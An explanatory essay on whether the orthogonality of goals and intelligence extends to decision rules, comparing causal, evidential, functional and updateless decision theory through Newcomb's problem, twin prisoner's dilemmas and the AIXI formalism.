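# Do the arguments for the orthogonality of goals and intelligence carry over to decision rules?

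## The orthogonality thesis, decision rules, and the proposed parallel

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its standard wording in a 2012 paper on the motives of advanced artificial agents. Stuart Armstrong defended a narrower version in 2013.

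An agent's goals and intelligence do not fully determine what it does. It also needs a decision rule, the procedure that takes its beliefs and its goal and returns a choice. Philosophers have written down a number of these rules, and a written account of one is called a decision theory. The leading candidates agree on nearly all problems but contradict each other on a small group, such as those involving predictors or copies. Nobody has settled which candidate is right, which raises the question of whether decision rules are like goals, in that a highly intelligent agent could use almost any of them, or more like arithmetic, which a highly intelligent agent needs to get right.

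### Bostrom's thesis and Armstrong's restriction

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, draws intelligence and motivation as two perpendicular axes, with a logically possible agent at each point of the graph. He argues that an intelligent search for the best plan can serve any goal. His examples include some deliberately silly ones, such as an artificial mind whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to compute decimals of pi forever.

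Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which is roughly what philosophers call instrumental rationality. He avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers use it to mean more than this, and he illustrates the difference with an example from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit imagines a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about those that will fall on a future Tuesday, though when Tuesday comes he minds the pain as much as anyone. When he plans ahead, he therefore chooses agony on a Tuesday over the mildest ache on any other day. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, since the man could still forecast and plan impeccably, and so be very intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

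Bostrom's case for the orthogonality thesis does not rely on David Hume's view that belief without desire never moves anyone to act. Hume's view would answer the objection that enough intelligence brings certain beliefs, for instance about what is good, and that these beliefs then move the agent to act on them. But Bostrom can also answer it if a sufficiently strong standing desire can override such beliefs, or if high intelligence does not produce them.

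He adds some qualifications. A very unintelligent system may be unable to have very complex motives, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. He also remarks in passing that an agent could be superintelligent without being fully instrumentally rational in every domain. This last point hardly matters for goals, but it may matter a lot for decision rules because it allows for a mind that is brilliant in general and mistaken about a few strange choices.

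In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally. Some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as the wish to be much less efficient, and it is hard to see how an agent with that wish could have become intelligent. Other goals are so complex that an agent could not function with them, for example because writing the goal down takes five planets' worth of material or checking it takes twenty years. Armstrong sets both kinds aside. He also drops the idea of goals and intelligence "varying freely", which would be hard to define for any real process, and discusses only which agents could exist. Since one can always make an agent less intelligent, he only needs to argue for the high end of the scale. His restricted thesis is that high-intelligence agents can exist with more or less any final goal, provided the goal is of feasible complexity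 and does not refer intrinsically to the agent's intelligence.

Bostrom defines intelligence as a set of skills, while Armstrong's slightly different definition is based on results. Armstrong prefers the term "efficiency", and his test is whether an agent can effectively achieve its goals across general situations, whatever goes on inside it. The two definitions are nearly equivalent when only the goal changes, but they can differ when the decision rule changes, because two agents might forecast equally well and still get different results.

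### Expected utility, and two ways to compute it

Most decision theories build on expected utility. A utility function describes an agent's final goal by assigning a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The expected utility of an act is the average of these numbers over the act's possible outcomes, weighted by each outcome's probability.

*Decision Theory FAQ* (Luke Muehlhauser and crazy88, 2013) describes a penniless person who can take either a million dollars for certain or a gamble with equal chances of three million dollars and nothing. The gamble pays more money on average. But suppose the first million would change this person's life and the next two would matter less, so that the utilities of zero, one million and three million dollars are 0, 1,000 and 1,500. Then the certain million has an expected utility of 1,000, and the gamble has an expected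 utility of 750.

Little of this is disputed, but decision theorists disagree about which probability goes into the sum, because "how probable is this outcome if I do that?" has two readings. The act can be evidence for the outcome or a cause of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the difference with a coin of unknown bias. Heads on the first toss is some evidence that the second will land heads too, but the first toss does not affect the second.

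Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the evidential reading. Writing a for an act, o for an outcome and U for utility, an EDT agent picks the act with the highest value of

EU(a) = Σₒ P(o | a) · U(o)

where P(o | a) is the ordinary conditional probability of the outcome given the act. Put loosely, the agent does whatever it would be gladdest to learn that it had done. Causal decision theory (CDT) puts a causal probability in the same place:

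EU(a) = Σₒ P(o | do(a)) · U(o)

The "do" operator comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) explains how it works. The agent has a map of what causes what. To evaluate an act, it sets the act to a certain value and recalculates everything causally downstream. Everything else stays the same, including the act's causes, so the operation removes any correlation between the act and those causes.

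Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference with someone who may take a \$1 bill or a \$100 bill but not both. Someone who learns that she took the \$1 might guess that she had a good reason, such as a stranger nearby who buys \$1 bills for \$1,000. But if she took the \$1 instead of the \$100 and nothing else changed, she would be poorer.

Some other formulations of CDT use the probability of statements of the form "if I were to do this, that would happen", and David Lewis's averages over hypotheses about what depends causally on the agent's acts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these formulations make equivalent recommendations wherever their background assumptions hold, so the formula with "do" can stand for all of them here.

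U is the same function in both formulas. Yudkowsky and Soares quote the philosopher James Joyce as saying that decision theories disagree about the standpoint from which to evaluate an act, not about what is valuable. One can therefore hold an agent's goal fixed and change only its rule, which makes the comparison with goals possible.

### Functional and updateless decision theory

Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares propose in the same paper, keeps the causal style of calculation but intervenes on the output of the agent's decision function instead of on its act. In the formula, "do(a)" becomes "do(my decision function returns a)". An FDT agent treats its choice as the output of a mathematical function and considers what would follow from each possible output. In this calculation, anything else that computes the same function, or models it accurately, changes along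 with the agent's own act. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which don't affect each other but, if both work, both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048. To use the formula, the agent needs a model of what depends on the function's output. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody yet knows how to build one from observation, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

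Updateless decision theory (UDT) is older. Wei Dai described it in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong that Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* dates to 13 August 2009. Dai's agent also chooses the output of its own algorithm wherever that algorithm runs, and it does so without first updating its probabilities on what it has seen. McAllister (2011), *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out a later form in which the agent computes the expected utility of every complete policy (every way of assigning an output to each possible input) and picks the best. The agent looks at its actual input only after choosing a policy, and then returns the output the policy prescribes.

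The problem of counterfactual mugging shows the effect. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for \$100, and on tails it pays the agent \$10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the \$100 on heads. Before the toss, the policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × \$10,000 − 0.5 × \$100 = \$4,950, so a UDT agent pays even when the coin has already landed heads. CDT and EDT agents refuse at that point, although, as the wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory* notes, both would have seen the value of agreeing if asked beforehand.

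### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known problem where the rules give different answers, and Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces an open box holding \$1,000 and a closed box holding either \$1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the closed box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Before the choice, a reliable predictor put the million in the closed box if it expected one-boxing and left the box empty if it expected two-boxing. The agent knows all of this, and the contents of the boxes are already fixed.

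| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the closed box only | \$1,000,000 | \$0 |
| Take both boxes | \$1,001,000 | \$1,000 |

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, as in Yudkowsky and Soares's version, and a dollar counts as one unit of utility. For an EDT agent, one-boxing is strong evidence that the million is there, so its expected utility is 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000. Two-boxing is strong evidence that the box is empty, so its expected utility is 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000. The EDT agent therefore takes one box. With these payoffs, it would do the same for any predictor that is right more than 50.05% of the time.

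A CDT agent assumes its act cannot change the earlier prediction, so it uses the same probability p that the closed box is full when evaluating either choice. One-boxing is then worth p × 1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth the same plus 1,000, so the agent takes both boxes whatever p is.

FDT and UDT agents take one box. They reason that the predictor's forecast is based on a model of their decision procedure, so the procedure's output determines, errors aside, both what they do and what the predictor expected. They arrive at the same numbers as EDT by different reasoning. One-boxers usually end up with much more money, and philosophers have long disagreed about whether that counts in favour of their rule.

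### The twin prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players who cannot communicate each choose to cooperate or defect. Here the agent knows that the other player, its twin, is an exact copy of it. Each cell of the table gives the agent's payoff first, then the twin's.

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Since the copy reasons in exactly the same way, an EDT agent treats its own cooperation as conclusive evidence that the twin cooperates. It compares the payoff of 3 for mutual cooperation with the payoff of 1 for mutual defection, and cooperates. An FDT or UDT agent also cooperates. It reasons that both players run the same decision procedure, so the only possible results are 3 each or 1 each.

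A CDT agent defects. If q is its probability that the twin cooperates, then cooperating is worth 3q and defecting is worth 5q + (1 − q) = 4q + 1. Defecting is therefore worth q + 1 more, which is at least one point whatever the agent believes about its twin. Lewis observed in 1979 that this case has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, with the twin's choice in place of the prediction.

In both problems, the other three rules agree with each other and disagree with CDT. EDT and FDT disagree in the smoking lesion problem, an imaginary case in which smoking is harmless but a hidden lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. The standard EDT agent refuses to smoke because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. CDT and FDT agents smoke because their choice does not affect whether they have the lesion, and the lesion contains no model of that choice. Yudkowsky and Soares point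 out that CDT, EDT and FDT all agree in simple settings, where events correlate with an agent's act only because the act causes them.

### The parallel thesis

Replacing "final goal" with "decision rule" in Armstrong's restricted thesis gives the parallel thesis, which holds that high-intelligence agents can exist with more or less any decision rule, provided the rule is of feasible complexity and does not refer intrinsically to the agent's intelligence.

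The provisos exclude much the same kinds of cases for decision rules as for goals. A rule that needs twenty years for each choice would cripple any agent, and the rule "do what a much less intelligent agent would do" requires the agent to act unintelligently. A new kind of problem arises when the goal refers to the rule. In *A desire that thwarts decision theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz considers an agent whose only basic desire is to not maximise expected utility. If the agent is certain of its own desires, then arguably every option has the same expected utility, so any choice maximises expected utility and the agent can never get what it wants. Such pairs of goals and rules should also be excluded.

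"More or less any" needs more care with decision rules than it did with goals. Oesterheld (2017), in *A comprehensive list of decision theories*, catalogues alternatives to CDT and EDT, including obscure and unpublished ones, and many simpler rules exist. Maximin picks the act whose worst outcome is least bad. In an example from Muehlhauser and crazy88, an agent can take \$1.01 for certain or an option that pays either \$1 or \$10,001.01. An agent using maximin takes the \$1.01, giving up a chance at ten thousand dollars to avoid the risk of getting one cent less. An agent that consistently chose this way would fail Armstrong's test of intelligence, however well it forecast. The thesis about decision rules is therefore too strong if it covers every procedure that anyone can write down. It becomes interesting for rules that make sensible use of beliefs and goals and agree in everyday cases,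 which means CDT, EDT, FDT, UDT and their near relatives. The thesis about goals needed no such restriction, and it covers even a goal like counting sand.

The parallel thesis also has three readings, which need different evidence.

Read as a claim about possibility, the parallel thesis states only that some possible algorithm is a highly capable CDT agent, another is a highly capable EDT agent, and so on. Bostrom seems to take at least part of this for granted. In a footnote to a discussion of what advanced agents might do, he imagines an EDT agent which believes that similar agents exist elsewhere in the universe. It might adopt a goal of altruism towards them because doing so is evidence that they will do the same. He does not suggest that such an agent would be too unintelligent to count as advanced.

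It is harder to say whether people could build such agents. Bostrom warns that his thesis is about logical possibility and does not imply that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal would be easy in practice. Armstrong does not claim to have proved the thesis for agents that people could build, and settles for the weaker claim that high intelligence puts extremely little constraint on what an agent's goal could be. Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* describes a strong form, on which an intelligent agent with a given goal involves no difficulty beyond what the goal itself demands. The counterpart for decision rules looks doubtful in at least one case, because FDT's proponents cannot yet say how an agent would get the map of dependencies that the rule needs.

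The remaining reading is about convergence, the possibility that capable agents might all end up with one rule, through training or by rewriting themselves, even though someone could have built in a different one. Armstrong discusses the same worry about goals. He uses "Convergence" for the view that every superintelligence of human design would have one of a small set of goals, and "Incompleteness" for the milder view that large categories of goals are out of reach. He notes that Incompleteness is enough to contradict orthogonality, but that people are often really arguing about Convergence. Denying convergence for decision rules means saying that capable agents could go on using different ones indefinitely.

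Yudkowsky makes a claim close to that denial in *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, a 2016 wiki entry about which features of a self-modifying AI would survive its attempts to improve itself. Trouble with general relativity would disappear as the AI became a better learner, but a desire for paperclips would survive, because an agent that wants paperclips also wants to keep wanting them. Yudkowsky thinks decision theories are like the desire for paperclips in this respect, so people can't count on an AI to fix what they would regard as a bad one. His support is that two different decision theories both "seem" to be stable under self-modification. This is a conjecture about two cases, which falls short of a claim about "more or less any" decision rule. If he is right, that counts against convergence. Even if he is wrong, the possibility reading can still hold, because an agent could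 have a decision rule that it would rewrite at the first opportunity.

The parallel is doubtful because goals and decision rules play different roles. A goal sets the standard by which an agent succeeds or fails. Changing the goal from proving theorems to counting sand changes that standard too, so the new agent need not do worse by its own standard. But if only the decision rule changes, the results can still be measured against the original goal. FDT's proponents argue for it on this basis. In Schwarz's account of their case in *On Functional Decision Theory*, they judge whether a pattern of behaviour is rational by how good it is for the agent. If intelligence is effectiveness at achieving goals, as it is for Armstrong, then a rule that reliably achieved less would make its user less intelligent by definition, and the parallel thesis would fail for that rule. The answer is less clear on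 Bostrom's definition, because it depends on whether choosing between CDT and EDT is part of means-ends reasoning, and so something an agent can be bad at, or a question that remains open after all the predicting and planning is done. The parallel therefore depends on whether any rule does reliably worse by the agent's own goal, and whether that amounts to a lack of intelligence.

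## Swapping the goal and swapping the rule in one planning program

The simplest argument for orthogonality is about how to build an agent. Armstrong applies Bostrom's point, that intelligent search can serve any goal, to agents that maximise a utility function. Such an agent plans, analyses its data and computes expected results in the same way whatever the function is, so a programmer can replace one function with another. If decision rules are like goals, a programmer should be able to replace them too.

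### The parts of a planner

Consider a program that chooses the act with the highest expected utility:

chosen act = arg max(a) Σₒ Pₐ(o) · U(o)

Here "arg max(a)" means the act a for which the sum is largest, and Pₐ(o) is the probability the program gives to outcome o when it considers act a. The program has three parts. U is the goal. The world model holds the program's probabilities about how things are and what leads to what. The choice step, which is the decision rule, works out Pₐ from the world model, computes the average of U for each act and picks an act.

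If a programmer replaces U, the program still forecasts with the same model and searches through acts in the same way, but replacing the choice step changes the search itself. In an earlier draft of his paper, Armstrong describes the utility function as packaged separately from the "intelligence module", meaning whatever part of the machine calculates which acts maximise expected utility. On that description, the decision rule is part of the intelligence module. A programmer who swaps the rule therefore changes part of what Armstrong counts as the agent's intelligence, and cannot assume that the new agent will be as capable as the old one.

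Armstrong limits the substitution argument to agents whose utility function is "prescriptive", meaning that someone wrote it into the program. A "descriptive" function only summarises an agent's preferences from outside, so it can't be taken out and replaced. Neural networks, genetic algorithms and humans have no separate utility function, and he argues for orthogonality in those cases in other ways. The same limit applies to swapping decision rules, since a trained network need not contain identifiable code that computes Pₐ.

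### A rule that defeats every goal

Bostrom's example goals of counting sand and computing pi can show the difference between swapping a goal and swapping a decision rule. A hypothetical machine on a beach has one day's battery. It can count sand all day, compute digits of pi all day, or split the day evenly. In a full day it can count 1,000 grains if the weather is dry but none if it is wet, and the chance of a wet day is 10%. It can compute 1,000 digits a day in any weather. The expected result is therefore 900 grains if it counts all day, and 450 grains and 500 digits if it splits the day.

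The table shows the expected result, measured by the machine's own goal, for three rules.

| Rule | Goal: grains counted | Goal: digits computed |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise expected utility | Counts all day: 900 | Computes all day: 1,000 |
| Pick an act at random | 450 on average | 500 on average |
| Minimise expected utility | Computes all day: 0 | Counts all day: 0 |

The world model is the same in all six cases. With the maximising rule, changing the goal changes what the machine does, but it still gets the best result available. The minimising rule replaces "arg max" with "arg min". The machine then uses its excellent forecasts to find the worst act, and it would do this for any goal its acts could affect. The rule is easy to write down and does not refer to the agent's intelligence, so it satisfies both provisos in the parallel thesis. If intelligence means achieving goals, the unrestricted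 thesis is false.

Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, prove a general result of this kind. They start from a measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007:

Υ(π) = Σ(μ) 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The policy π gives the agent's response to everything it might have seen so far. The sum runs over computable environments μ, and V(π, μ) is the policy's expected total reward in each. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for the environment, so simple environments count for more. Alexander and Hutter add negative rewards, or punishments, and give each agent a "dual" that acts as the original would if rewards and punishments were swapped. They show that the dual's score is exactly minus the original's, provided the measure gives equal weight to each environment and its mirror image, in which rewards and punishments are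 swapped. An agent that ignores rewards then scores zero, because its gains in one environment cancel its losses in the mirror image.

One could object that the minimiser may still be intelligent. Someone who gets every question wrong on a true-false test must know the answers, and we might suppose that she got them wrong on purpose. Alexander and Hutter similarly consider using the absolute value of the score, which assumes that an agent with a negative score wants punishment. They think this would fit Bostrom's thesis more closely. They decline to choose between the two measures, since the original score measures performance, while its absolute value measures the ability to push rewards consistently to either extreme.

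But this reply makes the minimiser intelligent by changing its goal. A machine that minimises the number of grains counted behaves like one that maximises the negative of that number. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe behaviour as the result of a planner p acting on a reward function R. Given any reward function, the negative planner −p does what p would do given the negative of that function, so the pair (−p, −R) produces the same behaviour as (p, R). Watching the agent therefore cannot settle which pair is the true one. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help either, because the two pairs are about equally complex.

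Armstrong's own informal test for having a goal also supports the reply. He says that an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. The minimiser reliably ends its day with no sand counted, so by this test it is a capable agent that wants sand to go uncounted.

But one can reinterpret the goal in this way for any rule. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that for any policy one can write a reward function that gives 1 for the act the policy prescribes and 0 for every other act. The policy is then optimal, however foolish it looks. If behaviour alone determines the goal, no agent has a bad decision rule. To ask whether one goal can go with different rules, one therefore has to identify the goal in some other way. For the planner above, the natural choice is the function the programmer wrote in for U. On that reading, the minimiser has the goal of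 counting sand but never achieves it.

The minimiser does slightly better under Bostrom's definition, because it is excellent at prediction and has to search just as hard as the maximiser. But the definition also includes means-ends reasoning, and the minimiser systematically picks means that prevent its end. Bostrom's allowance for lapses in particular domains doesn't help, since the minimiser fails in all of them.

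### Rules that agree in ordinary problems

The minimiser and the random picker are not counterexamples to the restricted version of the parallel thesis, which covers only rules, such as CDT, EDT and FDT, that agree in ordinary problems. But that version needs an account of what makes a problem ordinary.

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, supply most of one. They suppose that the world has a hidden state s, which the agent cannot see and which may influence both its act and the outcome. In Newcomb's problem, the hidden state is whether the closed box is full. The two rules then compute Pₐ as follows:

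EDT: Pₐ(o) = Σₛ P(o | s, a) · P(s | a)

CDT: Pₐ(o) = Σₛ P(o | s, a) · P(s)

The two formulas differ only in the last term. Unlike a CDT agent, an EDT agent updates its probability for the hidden state based on the act it is considering. If the act is no evidence about the hidden state, P(s | a) equals P(s) and the formulas give the same answer.

Their toxoplasmosis problem, a version of the smoking lesion problem, shows the effect of that term. A parasite makes its hosts fond of cats and also gives them unpleasant symptoms. Suppose an agent has to decide whether to pet a kitten, where petting it is worth 1 and having the parasite is worth −10. The parasite infects 80% of agents who pet the kitten, 20% of those who don't, and 50% of agents overall. For an EDT agent, petting is worth 1 − 8 = −7 and not petting is worth −2, so it doesn't pet the kitten. A CDT agent uses 50% in both calculations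 and gets −4 for petting and −5 for not petting, so it pets the kitten. If the parasite had no effect on anyone's fondness for cats, the EDT agent would use 50% too, and both would pet the kitten.

These formulas do not cover FDT. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent's choice is logically linked to the choice of an opponent with the same source code, and that their causal graphs leave this link out. An ordinary problem for all three rules is therefore one in which the act is evidence only about what it causes, and nothing else computes or models the agent's decision procedure.

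Programmers can swap CDT and EDT on a small scale. Everitt and colleagues wrote planners for both and ran them on five problems, including the two just mentioned. But the swap is less clean than a change of goal, because when an agent plans several steps ahead, EDT does not settle whether it should treat only its next act as evidence or its whole future policy. Suppose the agent can first pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it, and may or may not meet a kitten afterwards. An EDT agent that considers its whole policy reasons that it would not pet a kitten if it met one, takes this as a sign that it is healthy, and skips the doctor. An EDT agent that considers only its next act lacks this evidence and sees the doctor. CDT has just one extension to several steps, because a CDT agent never treats its own future acts as evidence.

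The choice of rule also affects what the world model has to contain. An EDT agent needs only the probabilities of acts and outcomes, while a CDT agent needs to know which of its uncertainties belong to the hidden state and which are later chance events. Everitt and colleagues show that a modeller can merge all the hidden states into one without changing the probability of anything the agent observes. EDT agents then behave as before, but a CDT agent behaves like an EDT agent that considers only its next act. There is no general principle yet for deciding which uncertainties to put in the hidden state. FDT also needs a map of logical dependencies, which its proponents cannot yet construct. By contrast, a new utility function works with the old world model as long as the model describes the outcomes that the function scores.

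### AIXI's formula

Armstrong also gives a more ambitious version of the substitution argument, based on AIXI, an ideal reward-maximising agent devised by Marcus Hutter. Any measurable goal can be paired with a reward signal, Armstrong argues, and AIXI works for whatever reward signal one plugs in. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the agent's choice in a single line, which is easier to read in two pieces:

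aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖ, rₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘ, rₘ) (rₖ + … + rₘ) · W

W = Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q)), over all programs q for which T(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ

AIXI interacts with its environment in numbered cycles. In the current cycle, k, it takes the act aₖ and then receives an observation oₖ and a reward rₖ. The last cycle is m, so the reward still to come is rₖ + … + rₘ.

W is the weight AIXI gives to one possible course of events. AIXI considers every program q that could be generating its environment, and W adds up the weights of those whose output matches the whole sequence of observations and rewards. T(q, a₁…aₘ) is what q outputs when it receives the agent's acts, where T is a universal computer, which can run any program. (Hutter calls it U.) The length of q in bits is ℓ(q), and each extra bit halves the program's weight, so AIXI favours simple explanations. It learns because programs that contradict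 its experience drop out of the sum.

Each Σ in the first line sums over the possible observations and rewards in one cycle, and each max picks the best act for that cycle. They alternate because a later act can depend on what the agent has seen by then. AIXI has the same parts as the simple planner. The rewards represent the goal, W is the world model, and the alternating sums and maxima are the choice step. Changing what earns a reward does not alter the rest of the formula.

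No computer can run AIXI exactly, but programmers have built approximations. Hutter reports that one learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simplified form of poker by trial and error, without being told the rules.

Armstrong calls AIXI the theoretically best agent of its kind, more successful than any other up to a finite constant. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that AIXI's success depends heavily on the choice of T. For any computable policy, they construct a T that makes AIXI give a very high prior probability to an environment in which departing from the policy means zero reward forever. AIXI then follows the policy unless the reward it expects from doing so is close to zero, so it never tests whether departing would end its reward. AIXI can score close to the minimum on the Legg-Hutter measure if the measure uses a different T. An earlier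 result showed that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter undermine this result by proving that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments.

A programmer can still give AIXI any reward after fixing T. But Armstrong needs the resulting agent to be highly intelligent, and that requires a sensible choice of T. Leike and Hutter's construction also shows that a component can be replaceable without being independent of intelligence, since changing AIXI's prior beliefs can ruin its performance even if its rewards and choice step stay the same.

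### What AIXI's optimality assumes

In AIXI's formula, the environment program q receives only the agent's acts, not the procedure that chose them. In *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, Hoang (2020) explicitly states the assumption that the expected reward for an act cannot depend on the agent's policy or on the probability the agent assigned to taking that act.

Hoang shows how much this excludes with a problem involving ten boxes. A predictor knows the probability that the agent gives to choosing each box, and it puts a prize in the lowest-numbered box to which the agent gives a probability of at most 10%. At least one box must qualify, because the ten probabilities add up to 100%. By its own estimate, the agent has at least a 90% chance of choosing an empty box. This holds for any agent that is not certain of its own choice, whatever its decision rule. AIXI avoids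 the problem only because its framework does not allow such a predictor.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) uses the word "dualistic" for agents like AIXI, which exist outside their environment and interact with it only through fixed channels. CDT and EDT recommend the same act in this setting. If we treat the unknown program q as the hidden state s, its weight 2^(−ℓ(q)) is the same whichever act AIXI considers next, so P(s | a) equals P(s). FDT also recommends that act, because AIXI's calculation contains no link between q and the agent's decision procedure.

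The assumption is explicit in Self-AIXI, a related agent that has beliefs about its own policy as well as its environment. Its prior probability for a policy and an environment together is the product of a separate weight for each. The agent may then learn something about its policy from its own acts, but nothing about the environment. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines a more general agent, joint AIXI, that does not require this independence.

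The dualistic setting does not properly accommodate the problems on which the rules disagree. Everitt and colleagues observe that Newcomb's problem cannot be properly stated there, because it is unclear what Pₐ should be. The twin prisoner's dilemma raises a different difficulty, because AIXI considers only environments whose probabilities a computer can approximate ever more closely from below. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that AIXI is not itself computable in this sense, so it does not consider environments that contain a second AIXI. An AIXI facing its twin would therefore give no weight to the environment it is actually in.

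AIXI therefore supports the claim that goals can be swapped, but gives no independent support for swapping decision rules. Within its framework, the restricted parallel thesis is trivially true, because CDT, EDT and FDT versions of AIXI would all act the same way and get equal Legg-Hutter scores. Outside the framework, the proofs of AIXI's optimality do not apply.

It is disputable how often the dualistic picture fails. Everitt and colleagues say it is accurate for a program that plays chess or Go, but they argue that problems like Newcomb's are fairly common, because spouses predict each other's faithfulness and employers predict whether their employees are trustworthy. Someone who can read an AI's source code may predict its behavior much more accurately than that. When the stakes are as uneven as in Newcomb's problem, the rules disagree even if the predictor is barely better than chance.

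Whether this threatens the restricted thesis depends on what counts as high intelligence. Armstrong defines a superhuman AI as one that would exceed the best human in all tasks "or almost all". The formulas don't rule out a CDT agent that meets that standard in research or engineering but gets only \$1,000 in Newcomb's problem. The minimiser, by contrast, would fail at any task it was given. So the restricted thesis is plausible if high intelligence is a threshold that an agent can pass with a few weak spots, but less secure if intelligence is a scale that ranks agents by everything they achieve.

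## Newcomb's problem: one goal, two rules, different earnings

Newcomb's problem shows most clearly how changing an agent's decision rule differs from changing its goal. Two copies of a planning program can have the same computing power, world model and goal of getting as much money as possible, and differ only in their choice step. The copy that uses EDT takes one box, as an FDT or UDT agent would, while the copy that uses CDT takes both.

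### What each rule earns

Suppose the predictor is right with probability p about both kinds of agent. The one-boxer gets the million when the predictor is right, and the two-boxer gets it when the predictor is wrong. Over many rounds, their average earnings are:

One-boxer: p × \$1,000,000

Two-boxer: (1 − p) × \$1,000,000 + \$1,000

The one-boxer's lead is therefore (2p − 1) × \$1,000,000 − \$1,000, which grows by \$20,000 with each percentage point of accuracy.

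| Predictor's accuracy | One-boxer's average | Two-boxer's average | One-boxer's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | \$500,000 | \$501,000 | −\$1,000 |
| 50.05% | \$500,500 | \$500,500 | \$0 |
| 60% | \$600,000 | \$401,000 | \$199,000 |
| 90% | \$900,000 | \$101,000 | \$799,000 |
| 99% | \$990,000 | \$11,000 | \$979,000 |

The break-even accuracy is close to 50% because the sure prize is so small compared with the large one. For a sure prize t and a large prize m, the break-even accuracy is ½ + t/(2m). If the open box held \$500,000 instead of \$1,000, the predictor would have to be right more than 75% of the time for one-boxers to come out ahead.

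Average earnings over many rounds are more informative than the result of a single round, in which a lucky two-boxer can win \$1,001,000. But if an agent's choice in one round influenced the next prediction, a CDT agent might also take only one box, to build a reputation. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, rules this out by supposing that the agents forget each round and always believe they are choosing only once.

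A third program has the EDT choice step but a different goal. It wants to own as many cardboard boxes as possible and doesn't care what is in them. It takes both boxes, the predictor usually predicts this, and at 99% accuracy the collector averages \$11,000, the same as the CDT agent. The collector still gets everything it wanted, so its unusual goal did not make it any worse at achieving that goal. The CDT agent wanted money, and it gets a ninetieth of what the one-boxer gets, although the two differ only in their rule.

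### The argument from earnings

Lewis (1981), in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, reports that one-boxers sometimes taunt two-boxers like him with the question "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, quotes a more careful version that Arif Ahmed and Huw Price published in 2012. Slightly reworded, and with the last two steps spelled out, it goes as follows:

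1. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers earn more on average than two-boxers.
2. Everyone can see that (1) is true.
3. So one-boxing foreseeably does better than two-boxing.
4. So anyone who follows CDT in Newcomb's problem must take the foreseeably worse option.
5. It is irrational to take an option that foreseeably does worse.
6. So it is irrational to follow CDT in Newcomb's problem.

The first premise follows from the description of the problem, so no experiment is needed to check it. Ahmed, quoted in the philosophical dialogue *Newcomb University*, says that one-boxing will enrich us as surely as fire will burn. Causalists (people who think CDT is right) mostly accept that one-boxers end up richer, so the argument depends on what "does worse" means in the fifth step.

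One could make this precise by saying that a rational agent maximises its expected return, meaning the average payoff among agents who choose as it does. Wells objects that an option's expected return in this sense is the same as its evidential expected utility. The premise would then be that rational agents follow EDT, which is what the argument was supposed to show.

He thinks one-boxers do better to present the argument as an inference to the best explanation: one-boxers are richer, and the best explanation is that they choose rationally and two-boxers don't. This version doesn't assume EDT at the start, but it fails if something else better explains the difference in wealth.

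### The million that was never on offer

Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, proposed another explanation. They say that if someone predicts behaviour very well and rewards predicted irrationality, "irrationality will be richly rewarded". Lewis quotes this passage and adds that the two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because the million was not there when they chose. He prefers the word "pre-rewarded", since nobody thinks that taking one box causes the money to appear.

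James Joyce defended the same reply in 1999. As Yudkowsky and Soares summarise it, he compares Newcomb's problem to the smoking lesion problem. He argues that an agent can't change what is in the closed box, just as she can't give herself the lesion by smoking, and that we shouldn't think less of her for being in a situation where people with rational dispositions are punished.

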